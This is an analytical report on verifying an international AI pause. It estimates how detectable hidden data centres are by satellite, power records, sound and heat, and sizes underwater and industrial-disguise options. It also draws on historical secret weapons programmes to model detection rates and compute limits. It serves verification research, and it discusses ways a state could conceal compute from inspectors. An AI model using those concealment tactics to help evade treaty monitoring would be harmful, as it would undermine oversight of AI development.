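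Converting power to chips adds another error. Suppose an undeclared site's cooling equipment implies 12.5 MW of power for computing. That is enough for about 9,600 H100s, or for 28,000 H100-equivalents at Omaha's projected ratio. If the cooling estimate could also be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the range is 4,800 to 57,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI narrows the range by working out which chips the owner was buying when the site opened, which would be hard to do for a secret programme.

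Measuring a known site is also much easier than finding an unknown one. Epoch AI says that some data centres will be too obscure for it to discover, and that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to significant AI compute. In early December it estimated that its catalogue covered 46 per cent of the world's working AI compute, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. This figure is a poor guide to how easily hidden sites could be found, because they would have no press releases and probably no public permits.

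Some large sites also lack obvious outdoor cooling fans, the most useful feature. Amazon's standard data centre has none, yet it can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, the company's own AI processors. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as operators pack more power into each building.

Infrared images could help with buildings like these. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) considers them particularly promising because computing hardware produces heat that is hard to mask. Scher and Thiergart add that a data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, unlike a building that warms up when people arrive for work. Both suggestions are plausible, but neither paper reports a trial.

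### How the signs fade as sites shrink

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how cooling equipment can make a smaller site stand out. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents has to get rid of about 10 MW of heat, usually through large water-cooled chillers or tall cooling towers on the ground, but the building needs only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building looks odd.

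A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can do without cooling towers and use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or the ground that also serve hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container, cooled by air-conditioning units like those on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings. Drones and aircraft would take sharper pictures than satellites, but the pictures would still show only the outside of the building, and a state can refuse to let them fly over.

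Analysts looking for smaller sites also have far more innocent buildings to rule out. Pilz and Heim (2023) estimated in *Compute at Scale* that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. The first range is probably too low, because the count missed many Chinese sites and many that companies run for themselves. Analysts could still examine a few thousand large sites one by one, but not every building with a chiller.

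Software could do the first round of sorting, but false alarms would be a problem. Suppose a program scans images of 200,000 commercial buildings, five of which contain hidden clusters, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. Inspectors would then have about 2,000 false leads and at most five real ones, so they would need a second source of information to shorten the list.

### Electricity records and supplies

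Electricity records are a second source. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while a cluster's consumption hardly changes. At 10 MW this pattern stands out in a power company's records, but cryptocurrency mines, some factories and large hospitals also run around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American government count of 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. At 1 MW the cluster is one of a great many similar customers.

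A foreign government cannot normally read those records, and a 130 MW site is too small to stand out in national totals. In a country with an average demand of 1,000 gigawatts (an assumption, though roughly right for China), it would account for 0.013 per cent. The state would have to hand over records for individual customers, or spies would have to obtain them. Scher and colleagues think states would share electricity data more readily than other intelligence because it is less sensitive.

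Inspectors can also track equipment. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for imports of chips and other critical components that exceed the known needs of declared sites, and asking banks to flag unusually large purchases of AI hardware. Blue Lantern, an American programme in which officials check who receives exported defence goods, both before and after shipment, is a precedent. AI chips are hard to track this way because of the front companies and missing invoices that already complicate the inventory. Chillers and transformers are hard to track because so many industries buy them. An order large enough for a 13 MW site would not stand out, and equipment made within the country never passes through foreign customs.

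### Underground sites, factories and private power

A state that expected others to search by satellite could build underground. Rock would hide the servers, but their heat would still have to escape, and digging a new cavern takes time and produces a lot of rubble. An old mine would be harder to detect, since it might need little new digging. Intelligence agencies already have ways to detect underground construction, though Scher and Thiergart caution that these may not distinguish a data centre from anything else. Seismic sensors can pick up the vibration of compressors and fans, but only from nearby, so Koopmanschap and Barten regard them as a way to confirm a suspicion, not to search a country.

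A cluster inside a heavy industrial plant is hard to find because the plant provides an innocent explanation for everything visible. A smelter, for example, already has power lines, a substation and a lot of waste heat. Suppose an aluminium smelter draws 500 MW and uses 14 megawatt-hours per tonne of metal. A hidden 13 MW cluster would take 2.6 per cent of its electricity, and a satellite image would probably not show the difference. An inspector with the smelter's accounts would have a better chance of finding it, because the electricity diverted over a year should have produced about 8,000 tonnes of aluminium.

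A site that generates its own power stays out of the power company's records, but large generators are visible. The owner of Colossus 2 installed gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi to power it, and TechSpot reports that Epoch AI's researchers could follow the turbines and batteries in public satellite images. Nobody was hiding them, though, and a smaller site would need much less equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that on-site generation may become normal for data centres and therefore less suspicious. Naval reactors are the extreme case, with an electrical output that Scher and Thiergart put at tens to low hundreds of megawatts. They think a state could covertly set up hundreds of megawatts of power, but not easily.

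### Underwater data centres

The sea has attracted attention as a hiding place because it cools the hardware and covers the building. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could secretly train a model there on 100,000 H100-equivalents. It begins with projects that companies have built or announced, and many of the figures for these projects come from the companies.

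| Project | Status | Depth | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Natick, phase 1 (California) | Ran for several months in 2015 | 11 m | One rack, about 24 servers |
| Microsoft Natick, phase 2 (Orkney) | Ran 2018–2020 | 36 m | 864 servers, 0.24 MW |
| Highlander (Hainan) | In commercial operation | 35 m | Two modules, about 800 servers in total |
| Highlander (Shanghai) | Running since May 2026, not fully submerged | 10–35 m | 2.3 MW, planned to reach 24 MW |
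| Subsea Cloud (Washington State) | Announced, no independent confirmation that it operates | 9 m | About 800 servers, 1 MW |
| NetworkOcean (San Francisco Bay) | Announced, lacks permits | Just below the surface | Test capsule of about 0.5 MW |

Teague and colleagues estimate that 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 150 to 200 MW, allowing for networking and denser hardware. That is more than 600 times the power of the second Natick underwater capsule, which contained no graphics processors. Teague and colleagues assume larger capsules of 2 MW each, so 75 to 100 would be needed, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. No independently verified underwater capsule has reached 2 MW.

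Maintenance would be the worst problem for a large underwater cluster. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 H100s would suffer an interruption every half hour. A technician on land can often fix the fault by cleaning or reconnecting a cable, but an underwater operator would have to raise the capsule or install enough spare equipment to work around it. The network would be easier to deal with than maintenance but harder than power and cooling, because a large cluster needs hundreds of switches and very short cables between racks. Submarine cables already carry far more than 200 MW, and Natick used only about 3 per cent of its power for cooling.

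Fewer than 1 per cent of Natick's servers failed in two years, about an eighth of the rate on land, perhaps because nobody could bump into them and the capsule contained nitrogen instead of air. But nitrogen does not prevent the optical faults common in large training clusters, and failed machines remain out of use until the capsule is raised. Teague and colleagues conclude that a rich state could overcome these obstacles at great expense and with long delays, but would have reason to only if it valued secrecy above cost and performance.

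They then assess three ways of finding such a cluster. The first is heat. The water temperature rises by roughly:

heat released ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of cluster × mixing depth)

By this estimate, a 150 MW cluster 300 metres wide in almost still water 35 metres deep would warm the water by about 0.7°C, or by about 2.4°C in summer, when only the top 10 metres mix. Sea-surface temperatures vary by 0.3 to 0.5°C even in the steadier ocean basins, so a satellite might notice the warming in a lake or sheltered bay. Along most open coasts, currents would dilute the heat too much. Satellites have followed the warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometres, but that plant has a capacity of about 5,900 MW and releases its heat at the surface.

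Sound is a little more promising. Transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, depending on the electricity supply, and the whole cluster's estimated noise is somewhat lower than an offshore wind turbine's. A floating sensor could probably detect it from 5 to 20 kilometres away. Territorial waters extend about 22 kilometres from the coast, so the sensor would usually have to be inside them. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequency, so inspectors would probably need an underwater vehicle with sonar to confirm the source.

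Satellite cameras and radar can observe the construction of an underwater capsule, although they cannot see the capsule itself once it is 30 metres down. Only 14 to 17 countries can design and build full-sized submarines, which require similar pressure-resistant hulls. About 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables such a cluster would need. These ships carry transponders, and radar can reveal a ship that has switched its transponder off. Repeated maintenance visits would provide further chances to detect the site.

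Teague and colleagues think an underwater cluster is possible but much less likely than an underground site or a disguised industrial building, both of which are far easier to maintain. The disguised building also needs only ordinary deliveries and workers. Teague and colleagues still recommend that intelligence agencies follow underwater technology. Their case that an underwater cluster is unlikely is fairly convincing if the cluster is built after monitoring begins. It is weaker for one built before then, because a finished cable looks like any other cable, and the detection ranges are rough calculations that nobody has checked against a working capsule. A state would have little reason to put a very small cluster underwater, since 1 or 2 MW is already hard to spot on land.

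### One large site or many small ones

A state with 100,000 hidden H100s could put them in one 130 MW site, ten of 13 MW or a hundred of 1.3 MW. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips, which would use about as much power as 5,500 American homes. This is one reason they would have inspectors focus on tracking chips instead of searching for data centres.

But splitting up the chips also gives inspectors more sites to find. If they have the same independent chance *p* of finding each of *n* sites, then:

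chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose searchers have a 60 per cent chance of finding a single large site. Splitting it into 20 smaller sites lowers the risk that at least one is found only if the chance of finding each is below about 4.5 per cent. For 100 sites, the threshold is about 0.9 per cent. Satellites alone might well have a lower chance than that of finding a 1.3 MW building with ordinary air conditioning.

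But small sites can also be discovered in ways that don't depend on overhead imagery. Each needs a building, a power connection, guards and somebody to replace broken parts. If each site needs at least ten people to cover every shift, a hundred sites need at least a thousand people, any of whom might talk. The sites also need more suppliers, and fast links between them if they are to train one model together. The chances of finding each site are not independent either. An invoice for identical chillers at 40 addresses could expose all 40 sites at once, while a disguise that fools inspectors at one site may fool them at all the others.

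A state that spreads its chips across many sites loses fewer of them each time inspectors find a site. Finding one of a hundred equal sites proves a violation, but leaves 99 per cent of the chips in use until inspectors find the rest.

### Which sizes could stay unseen

The only detection test behind the size limits in these studies was small. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Joshua Clymer's program for classifying satellite images identified every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Those four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, so the sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, and the true detection limit could be anywhere in that range. The 5,000-chip sites that worry Scher and Thiergart fall within it. The small sample also limits what the perfect score above 10 MW shows, since a program that finds 20 sites out of 20 could still miss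 about one in seven such sites.

The test concerned power, so the number of chips it corresponds to changes over time. Ten megawatts can power about 7,700 H100s, or 23,000 H100-equivalents at Omaha's projected ratio. If inspectors found 98.5 per cent of a stock of two million chips, they would miss 30,000. If those were H100s, they would need 39 MW, which a state could divide among three 13 MW sites or thirty 1.3 MW sites.

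A site on land with 100,000 H100s would be hard to hide because it needs as much power as a city. Koopmanschap and Barten also consider concealment difficult at this size, though they cannot rule it out. Sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents or fewer look easy to hide from satellites and in electricity records. A site with 10,000 would probably be noticeable if nobody tried to disguise it, but it is unclear whether deliberately concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 would be detected. Intelligence agencies may be better at finding sites than public researchers, who cannot see the agencies' methods. None of these studies gives a tested detection figure for a deliberately concealed site of any size, whether underground, inside a factory or on the seabed.

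## How long a secret programme stays secret

Satellites and electricity records show a site only from the outside, but the people who build, supply and run it know what is inside. Several well-documented secret weapons programmes were exposed by one of these people or by a file one of them kept. Inspectors looking for hidden AI chips would also depend on such people and files, especially for sites too small to stand out from above.

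### How secrets get out

Defectors leave the country and tell a foreign government what they know, while whistleblowers report from within, perhaps to inspectors through a channel that the agreement protects. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective. Both have strong precedent, and people can answer questions on many subjects, such as how developers trained a model or how many chips a factory made.

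But somebody has to be willing to talk, and a state with a secret programme picks its staff for loyalty, watches them and can punish their families. An agreement could offer informants money and asylum for themselves and their relatives, or let inspectors choose whom to interview and talk to them abroad. The UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq that right in 2002, though they hardly used it before war began in March 2003.

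Intercepted messages can expose a programme even if everyone in it is loyal. A hidden project has to recruit, order parts and report to its leaders, and sooner or later somebody does so by phone or on a networked computer. Encryption hides what people write but not always who is writing to whom. Intelligence agencies seldom publish their successes or failures, so outsiders can't say how often interception exposes a secret programme.

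Purchases leave records with sellers, shippers and banks. In October 2003 Western governments had a German-owned ship diverted to Italy and found centrifuge parts on their way to Libya, which gave up its secret nuclear programme two months later. Chip purchases leave similar records, and smuggling cases compiled by Epoch AI show that investigators can trace some of them. But the chips have been shipped long before a case reaches court, and an invoice rarely shows what the buyer wanted them for.

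Scientists can also give a project away by falling silent. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, suspected a bomb project, and wrote to Stalin. An AI researcher who stops attending conferences and contributing to public code might attract similar suspicion. So few people can do frontier research that inspectors could keep a list of them.

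The list would produce many false leads. Many company researchers already publish little, and a pause would push people out of frontier jobs. Suppose that inspectors follow 20,000 researchers, that 2,000 change or leave jobs in an ordinary year, and that a hidden project recruits another 200. Even if all 200 recruits drop out of sight, only one in eleven of the people to check would be a real lead. Inspectors could clear most of the others by finding them at their new workplaces, but that would take time and the host state's cooperation.

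### How many people a hidden project needs

No covert AI project has come to light, so any estimate of how many people one would need has to start from open projects. The Chinese developer DeepSeek credited roughly 200 people in its December 2024 report on the V3 model, and Meta credited more than 500 in its report on Llama 3. Those lists probably leave out most of the people who built and ran the data centres. In the illustrative table below, the number of researchers is based on these team sizes, and the numbers for other staff are guesses.

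| Work | 10,000 H100-equivalents, one or two sites | 100,000 H100-equivalents, several sites |
|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering | 50–200 | 200–600 |
| Running and repairing the sites | 30–100 | 150–500 |
| Buying and moving equipment | 20–50 | 50–200 |
| Guards, administrators and officials | 50–150 | 150–500 |
| Total | 150–500 | 550–1,800 |

The true totals could easily lie outside these ranges. A project that copies published methods needs fewer researchers than one that invents its own, and AI systems that write code reduce the number further. A project that only runs an existing model might need only a few dozen people. Spreading the chips over many small sites would require more people.

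Not everyone on the payroll could reveal the project's purpose. A construction crew may believe it is building an ordinary data centre, and a guard may know only that the building is important. They could still give inspectors an address, which may be enough if inspectors have the right to go there.

### Five programmes that came to light

Start dates for secret programmes are approximate, because the work often grows out of legitimate research. The date when foreign intelligence discovered a programme is usually even less certain.

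| Programme | Start | Known to foreign intelligence | Known to the public | Main means of discovery | Progress by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, electromagnetic enrichment | About 1982 | Mid-1991 | July 1991 | Defector, then inspections | Small amounts of enriched uranium |
| Iran, Natanz | About 2000 | By 2002, perhaps earlier | August 2002 | Exile group | Pilot plant unfinished |
| Iran, Fordow | About 2006 | Before 2009 | September 2009 | Unpublished intelligence | Halls dug, no centrifuges |
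| Syria, al-Kibar | About 2001 | Spring 2007 | Autumn 2007, details in April 2008 | Photographs from inside | Reactor nearly complete |
| Soviet biological weapons | About 1973 | Suspected in the 1970s, confirmed in 1989 | 1992 | Defector | Production on an industrial scale |

Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited its main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha. Iraqi engineers developed electromagnetic separation elsewhere on the same site, and later at separate plants. The United States had used this method to enrich uranium in the 1940s and then given it up. Foreign agencies had been tracking Iraqi purchases for centrifuges, a different method, and missed this one. After the Gulf War a defector described the equipment, and in June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying it away while Iraqi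 guards fired warning shots.

Iraq's secret plants had enriched little uranium by then, but Iraq also had a crash plan to extract bomb material from reactor fuel under IAEA inspection. Baker (2023) concludes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite the inspections.

Iran bought centrifuge designs in 1987 from the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan's network, and experimented for years before it began building an enrichment plant near Natanz. The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile opposition group, named the site in August 2002. Foreign intelligence agencies may already have known about it, and people have long speculated that one of them supplied the group's information. When IAEA officials visited in February 2003, they saw about 160 assembled centrifuges in a pilot plant and underground halls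 meant for about 50,000.

Iran dug its next plant, Fordow, into a mountain near Qom. It reported the plant to the IAEA in September 2009, apparently because it realised that others knew, and the American, British and French leaders revealed it publicly a few days later. American officials said they had followed the site for several years. They had kept quiet while they built their case, probably for longer than most of the AI pauses under discussion would last.

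Syria built a reactor near al-Kibar with North Korean help. The reactor was suited to making plutonium, and a shell disguised its shape. American analysts had reportedly noticed the building in satellite images but could not tell what it was for. In 2007 Israel obtained photographs from inside it, reportedly by copying a Syrian official's computer, and bombed the reactor that September before it started running.

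The Soviet biological programme is the most worrying of the five for anyone who relies on leaks. The Soviet Union signed the convention banning biological weapons in 1972 and soon afterwards expanded its weapons work behind a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and foreign governments could not prove otherwise. They got firm confirmation of the programme in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. By then the programme could make several agents, including anthrax and smallpox, in large quantities. Britain and the United States pressed the Soviet government in private, and Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme existed.

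The table is biased because all five programmes in it were discovered. A programme that ended undetected, or is still running in secret, can't appear there, so discovery looks more certain than it is. There is a weaker bias in the opposite direction, because programmes that foreign agencies caught and stopped within a few months rarely become famous, and some probably never became public.

### Where the nuclear comparison holds and where it fails

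Baker examined the verification of treaties on nuclear non-proliferation, American and Soviet (later Russian) arms limits, and nuclear test bans. For each purpose, the strongest widely used verification system has had no known major failure. States made only a few known attempts at serious violations under these systems, and the systems detected all of them. The word "known" matters here for the same reason as in the list of cases.

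The older IAEA system was weaker than its successors and did worse. It concentrated on facilities that states had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Even so, in each case either outsiders discovered the weapons programme or the state abandoned it before it had a weapon.

The IAEA looks for undeclared nuclear facilities by combining its own limited information with voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, then inspecting suspect sites. These inspections are much more common in countries that have accepted an Additional Protocol, an agreement that makes them politically easier. A search for hidden AI chips would likewise probably need intelligence agencies to locate suspect sites and inspectors to gather evidence that other governments can accept.

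According to Baker, inspectors for both nuclear and AI agreements have to check companies as well as governments, protect secrets, deal with well-funded cheats and account for items that also have civilian uses. He concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of an AI agreement would be no worse than ones that states managed in nuclear arms control. This conclusion covers only large-scale training on specialised chips. It also depends on developing secure, affordable ways to check what chips are doing, and on setting up an initial verification system that governments can strengthen quickly when they have the political will.

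The strongest nuclear inspection systems all followed weaker ones, and governments greatly strengthened the IAEA's only after the near miss in Iraq. An AI pause that began now would have neither an earlier system to build on nor a near miss to learn from. The older IAEA system is therefore the more realistic comparison for a first AI pause, and it had a poor record on undeclared sites.

The comparison is also weaker because a training run leaves no trace outside the building comparable to those of nuclear work. Enriched uranium leaves particles that inspectors can pick up with a cloth, and a nuclear explosion sends out waves and airborne particles that a network of 300 stations can detect. In this respect, a hidden AI cluster is closer to the Soviet laboratories, whose equipment looked much like that of a vaccine factory, than to an enrichment plant.

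Inspectors also have to find a secret AI programme earlier than a nuclear one. Natanz and al-Kibar could not produce bomb material before they were complete, so discovery during construction came early enough. AI chips can do useful work the day they are switched on, and the operator can copy a trained model to another site before inspectors arrive. Stopping the programme then does not recover everything it has produced.

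Some differences favour the inspectors. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, whereas uranium ore is widespread, and the chips must be replaced as they wear out. Baker's point about political priorities is harder to assess. In 2023 he thought states would accept a smaller verification burden for AI than for nuclear weapons because they took the threat less seriously, but that this could change if the risks became more pressing.

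### What Plan A estimates about detection

The AI Futures Project has written a supplement to Plan A on covert AI projects. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo says that worry about secret state projects was one of the main motives for the plan from the start. His team imagined the Chinese Communist Party building a covert project underneath a hydroelectric power station. They worked out how much electricity it would need, how smuggled chips would get there and how fast its AI would improve. The location makes sense because a power station would disguise the site much as a smelter would.

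A passage from the supplement, which a reader quoted in an online discussion, estimates how much AI compute China could acquire before the United States had unambiguous evidence of a violation. It assumes that the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently and that a competent Chinese effort begins one year before the deal. The estimate is between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a probability of 80 per cent. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, three times the covert project's stock in the published scenario. The estimate does not allow for the chance that somebody discovers the project later.

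"Unambiguous" is a demanding standard. American agencies might have strong suspicions long before they had proof, as they did about the Soviet biological programme, and a government might act on suspicion alone. Whether acting on suspicion helps the agreement depends on how often the suspicion is wrong.

In the scenario, the AI Futures Project also puts the chance that a covert project stays undetected and progresses fast enough to win at less than 10 per cent, and infers that China would not find the attempt worthwhile. This figure combines two probabilities, so it cannot be read as a detection rate. A project with an 80 per cent chance of staying hidden and a 10 per cent chance of being fast enough would succeed 8 per cent of the time, as would one with a 20 per cent chance of staying hidden and a 40 per cent chance of being fast enough. The chance of detection would be 20 per cent in the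 first case and 80 per cent in the second.

A reader on the group's blog disputes the inference, arguing that China gains from the deal even if its covert project fails, because the deal slows the United States down. That is true, but China would get the same benefit by complying with the deal. The covert project adds a chance of winning and a risk that its discovery ends the deal. The less-than-10-per-cent figure is relevant to whether the chance is worth the risk. A government that expected the deal to collapse anyway would worry less about discovery.

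In replies to readers, the team behind the plan wrote that, in the scenario, better technology makes the parties very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. This technology includes lie detectors and methods of checking AI work without exposing its contents. Even without it, the team thinks others would very likely discover a project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, though it is less sure of this. The replies give no annual detection rate for either case.

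### What lie detectors have shown so far

Reliable lie detection would make a secret programme much harder to hide. Inspectors could ask a few hundred officials and researchers whether they knew of an undeclared site, and the programme could stay secret only if everyone who knew about it avoided being questioned. Present methods are far from reliable.

The polygraph records breathing, pulse and sweating while the subject answers questions. In 2003 the US National Research Council reviewed the evidence and found that the polygraph does better than chance in tests about specific incidents but makes too many errors to screen a workforce. In the council's example of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, a test set to catch eight of the spies would also flag almost 1,600 innocent people. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed two polygraph tests while he was selling secrets to Moscow.

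Brain scans have separated lies from truth well in some laboratory studies, but the subjects were volunteers with little at stake. In an experiment published in 2011, volunteers largely defeated the scan by making finger and toe movements too small to see. A state could train its staff far more thoroughly before they were interviewed.

AI might improve lie detection by 2040, as the scenario expects. For a pause in the next few years, interviews are more useful for finding inconsistent stories and giving frightened people a chance to talk. The state also has some control over who is interviewed, and even a perfect lie detector wouldn't help if inspectors never met anyone who knew the secret.

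### The survival formula

Suppose that a hidden programme faces a constant detection rate *h*, measured per year. Divide a period of *T* years into *n* short steps. The chance of detection in each step is about *hT/n*, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − *hT/n*)ⁿ. As the steps become shorter, this approaches:

chance of staying hidden for T years = exp(−hT)

At *h* = 0.5 per year, the programme has a 78 per cent chance of staying hidden for six months and a 22 per cent chance of staying hidden for three years. The chance of detection within the first year is 39 per cent rather than 50 per cent, because the rate applies only while the programme is still hidden. At low rates, *h* and the chance of detection within the first year are almost the same.

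| Detection rate per year | Hidden after 6 months | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 0.14 | 93% | 87% | 66% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 61% | 22% | Less than 1% |
| 1 | 61% | 37% | 5% | Less than 0.01% |

The 0.14 in the second row is a rough figure from the five historical programmes. Foreign intelligence had firm knowledge of Iraq's programme about 9 years after it started, Natanz after 2, al-Kibar after 6 and the Soviet programme after 16. The estimate assumes 2 years for Fordow, since the real date is secret. The total is five discoveries in 35 years of hiding, or 0.14 a year. Counting Iran's enrichment work from the purchase of the designs in 1987, instead of from the construction of Natanz, lowers the rate to 0.10. Adding one hypothetical programme that has stayed secret for 20 years to the original five lowers it to 0.09.

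Five cases are too few to give a precise rate, but they suggest that 0.5 is optimistic unless an agreement gives inspectors much better access than they had in Iraq or the Soviet Union. An agreement might do that, because several governments would be looking for AI sites from the start, with the right to visit suspicious places and money to pay informants.

A percentage can be converted to a rate only if it comes with a time period. In a discussion of a stricter plan that would dismantle the supply chain for AI chips, one participant put the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project at over 70 per cent. If that means 70 per cent within three years, *h* is 0.40, but over ten years it would be 0.12, close to the historical figure.

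Staff numbers can also be used to estimate *h*, but the estimate is unreliable because it depends heavily on the assumed risk per insider. If each of 1,000 insiders independently has a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of exposing the programme, *h* is 0.5. The Soviet programme gives a much lower figure. Assuming, for illustration, an average of 20,000 staff over 16 years, it had one decisive defection in 320,000 person-years, or about three per million per year. At that rate, 1,000 insiders would give an *h* of only 0.003. The Soviet case is extreme, since most staff knew little of the whole programme and could not leave the country, but it is still a reason not to assume that a secret shared by a thousand people must come out quickly.

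### Why the rate would change over time

A constant rate simplifies the arithmetic, but a real programme goes through phases. It deals with many outsiders while it is buying chips, building and recruiting, and can cut most of those contacts once it is running. If the rate changes between phases, each phase's rate is multiplied by its length, and the exponent is the sum of the results.

For example, suppose the detection rate is 1 per year during a year of acquisition and building, and 0.2 per year afterwards. A state that starts building when the agreement begins has a 61 per cent chance of staying undetected for the first six months. A state that finished building beforehand, and is still undetected when the agreement begins, has a 90 per cent chance over the same period. Preparing before the baseline declaration is therefore very valuable to a state that plans to cheat, and intelligence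 work that begins only after signature may miss the year when the programme is easiest to detect.

The rate can also go up again. Broken chips need replacing, so buyers return to the market. Employees leave, quarrel with their superiors or come to fear what they are building. If the programme produces a capable model and the state uses it, the results may raise suspicion. Inspectors get better with practice, and one informant may lead them to others. Better disguises would lower the rate, as would AI tools that let a project manage with fewer people.

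Even if each programme has a constant detection rate, the average rate among those still hidden falls over time if some are more careful than others. Imagine a large number of hidden programmes, half of them careless, with a detection rate of 1 per year, and half careful, with a rate of 0.1. After three years, 5 per cent of the careless ones and 74 per cent of the careful ones are still hidden, so about 94 per cent of the survivors are careful. The average detection rate has fallen from 0.55 to about 0.16. Inspectors who judged their chances by the many programmes they caught in the first year would expect to find the rest far sooner than they actually would.

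## How much training a hidden cluster can do

If a state uses all its hidden chips for a single training run, the training compute is number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × running time in seconds. The table below applies this formula to four example clusters, again assuming a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each H100 and 40 per cent utilisation. At that rate, each chip contributes about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days.

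| H100s | FLOP in 90 days | FLOP in one year | The 90-day total compared with known models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 × 10²² | 2 × 10²³ | A four-hundredth of GPT-4 (2 × 10²⁵) |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | About the same as DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10²⁴) |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | One and a half times GPT-4 |
| 100,000 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | Three fifths of Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶) |

The models in the last column are included for historical comparison. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, and xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known. Developers rarely publish how much compute they used for training. When they disclose too little for a direct estimate, Epoch AI infers a language model's training compute from its benchmark scores, so some of the figures are rough.

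The assumptions can be checked against DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek reported took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. Dividing 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by that time gives about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each chip, or 30 per cent of the assumed peak. The rate was no higher even though DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 can process twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The table may therefore be slightly generous to a hidden cluster, although a team that made full use of 8-bit arithmetic could exceed its figures.

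A developer also needs compute for experiments before the final training run. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas says that developers test their methods first because a long run is an expensive bet. If a hidden programme spent half of its year on experiments, only half of the one-year compute total would be left for the final run.

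### The size of a frontier run in 2026

There is no published estimate of similar quality for the closed models of 2026. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities in November, but as of early December, Epoch's running list of its publications, *Our latest work*, contained no estimate of either model's training compute.

Two forum posts offer informal guesses about training compute. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* suggests 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a closed 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* suggests that the largest models of late 2025 are the right size for 10 to 25 times GPT-4's compute, which would be 2 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

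The long-run trend gives a somewhat higher figure for 2026. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020. A year of growth at that rate from Grok 4 would give 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026. None of this is strong evidence, but a frontier run in late 2026 probably takes roughly 1 × 10²⁷ to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Grok 4's total is therefore a low benchmark for a hidden cluster, and 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP is more realistic.

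Reaching either total would not guarantee a frontier model. Transformer notes that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect xAI lacked improvements its rivals had made to their methods. A hidden team without the best researchers could have the same problem.

### The limits in the draft agreement

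The draft by Scher and colleagues sets its limits far below these totals. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training, the further training of a finished model, above 10²³ FLOP. Developers would have to report any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance and open their code and data to inspection. They could use only methods from an approved list and would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors.

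The 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling is about a third of the compute that DeepSeek used to train V3. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, explains why the ceiling is so low. Nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerously capable AI. Scaling laws relate training compute to a model's accuracy at predicting text, but nobody can reliably translate that accuracy into real-world abilities. Scaling laws also assume that methods and data stay the same. MIRI expects one or two years to pass before any agreement takes effect, and by then better methods would let developers train a more capable model with 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI admits that the number is still a gamble.

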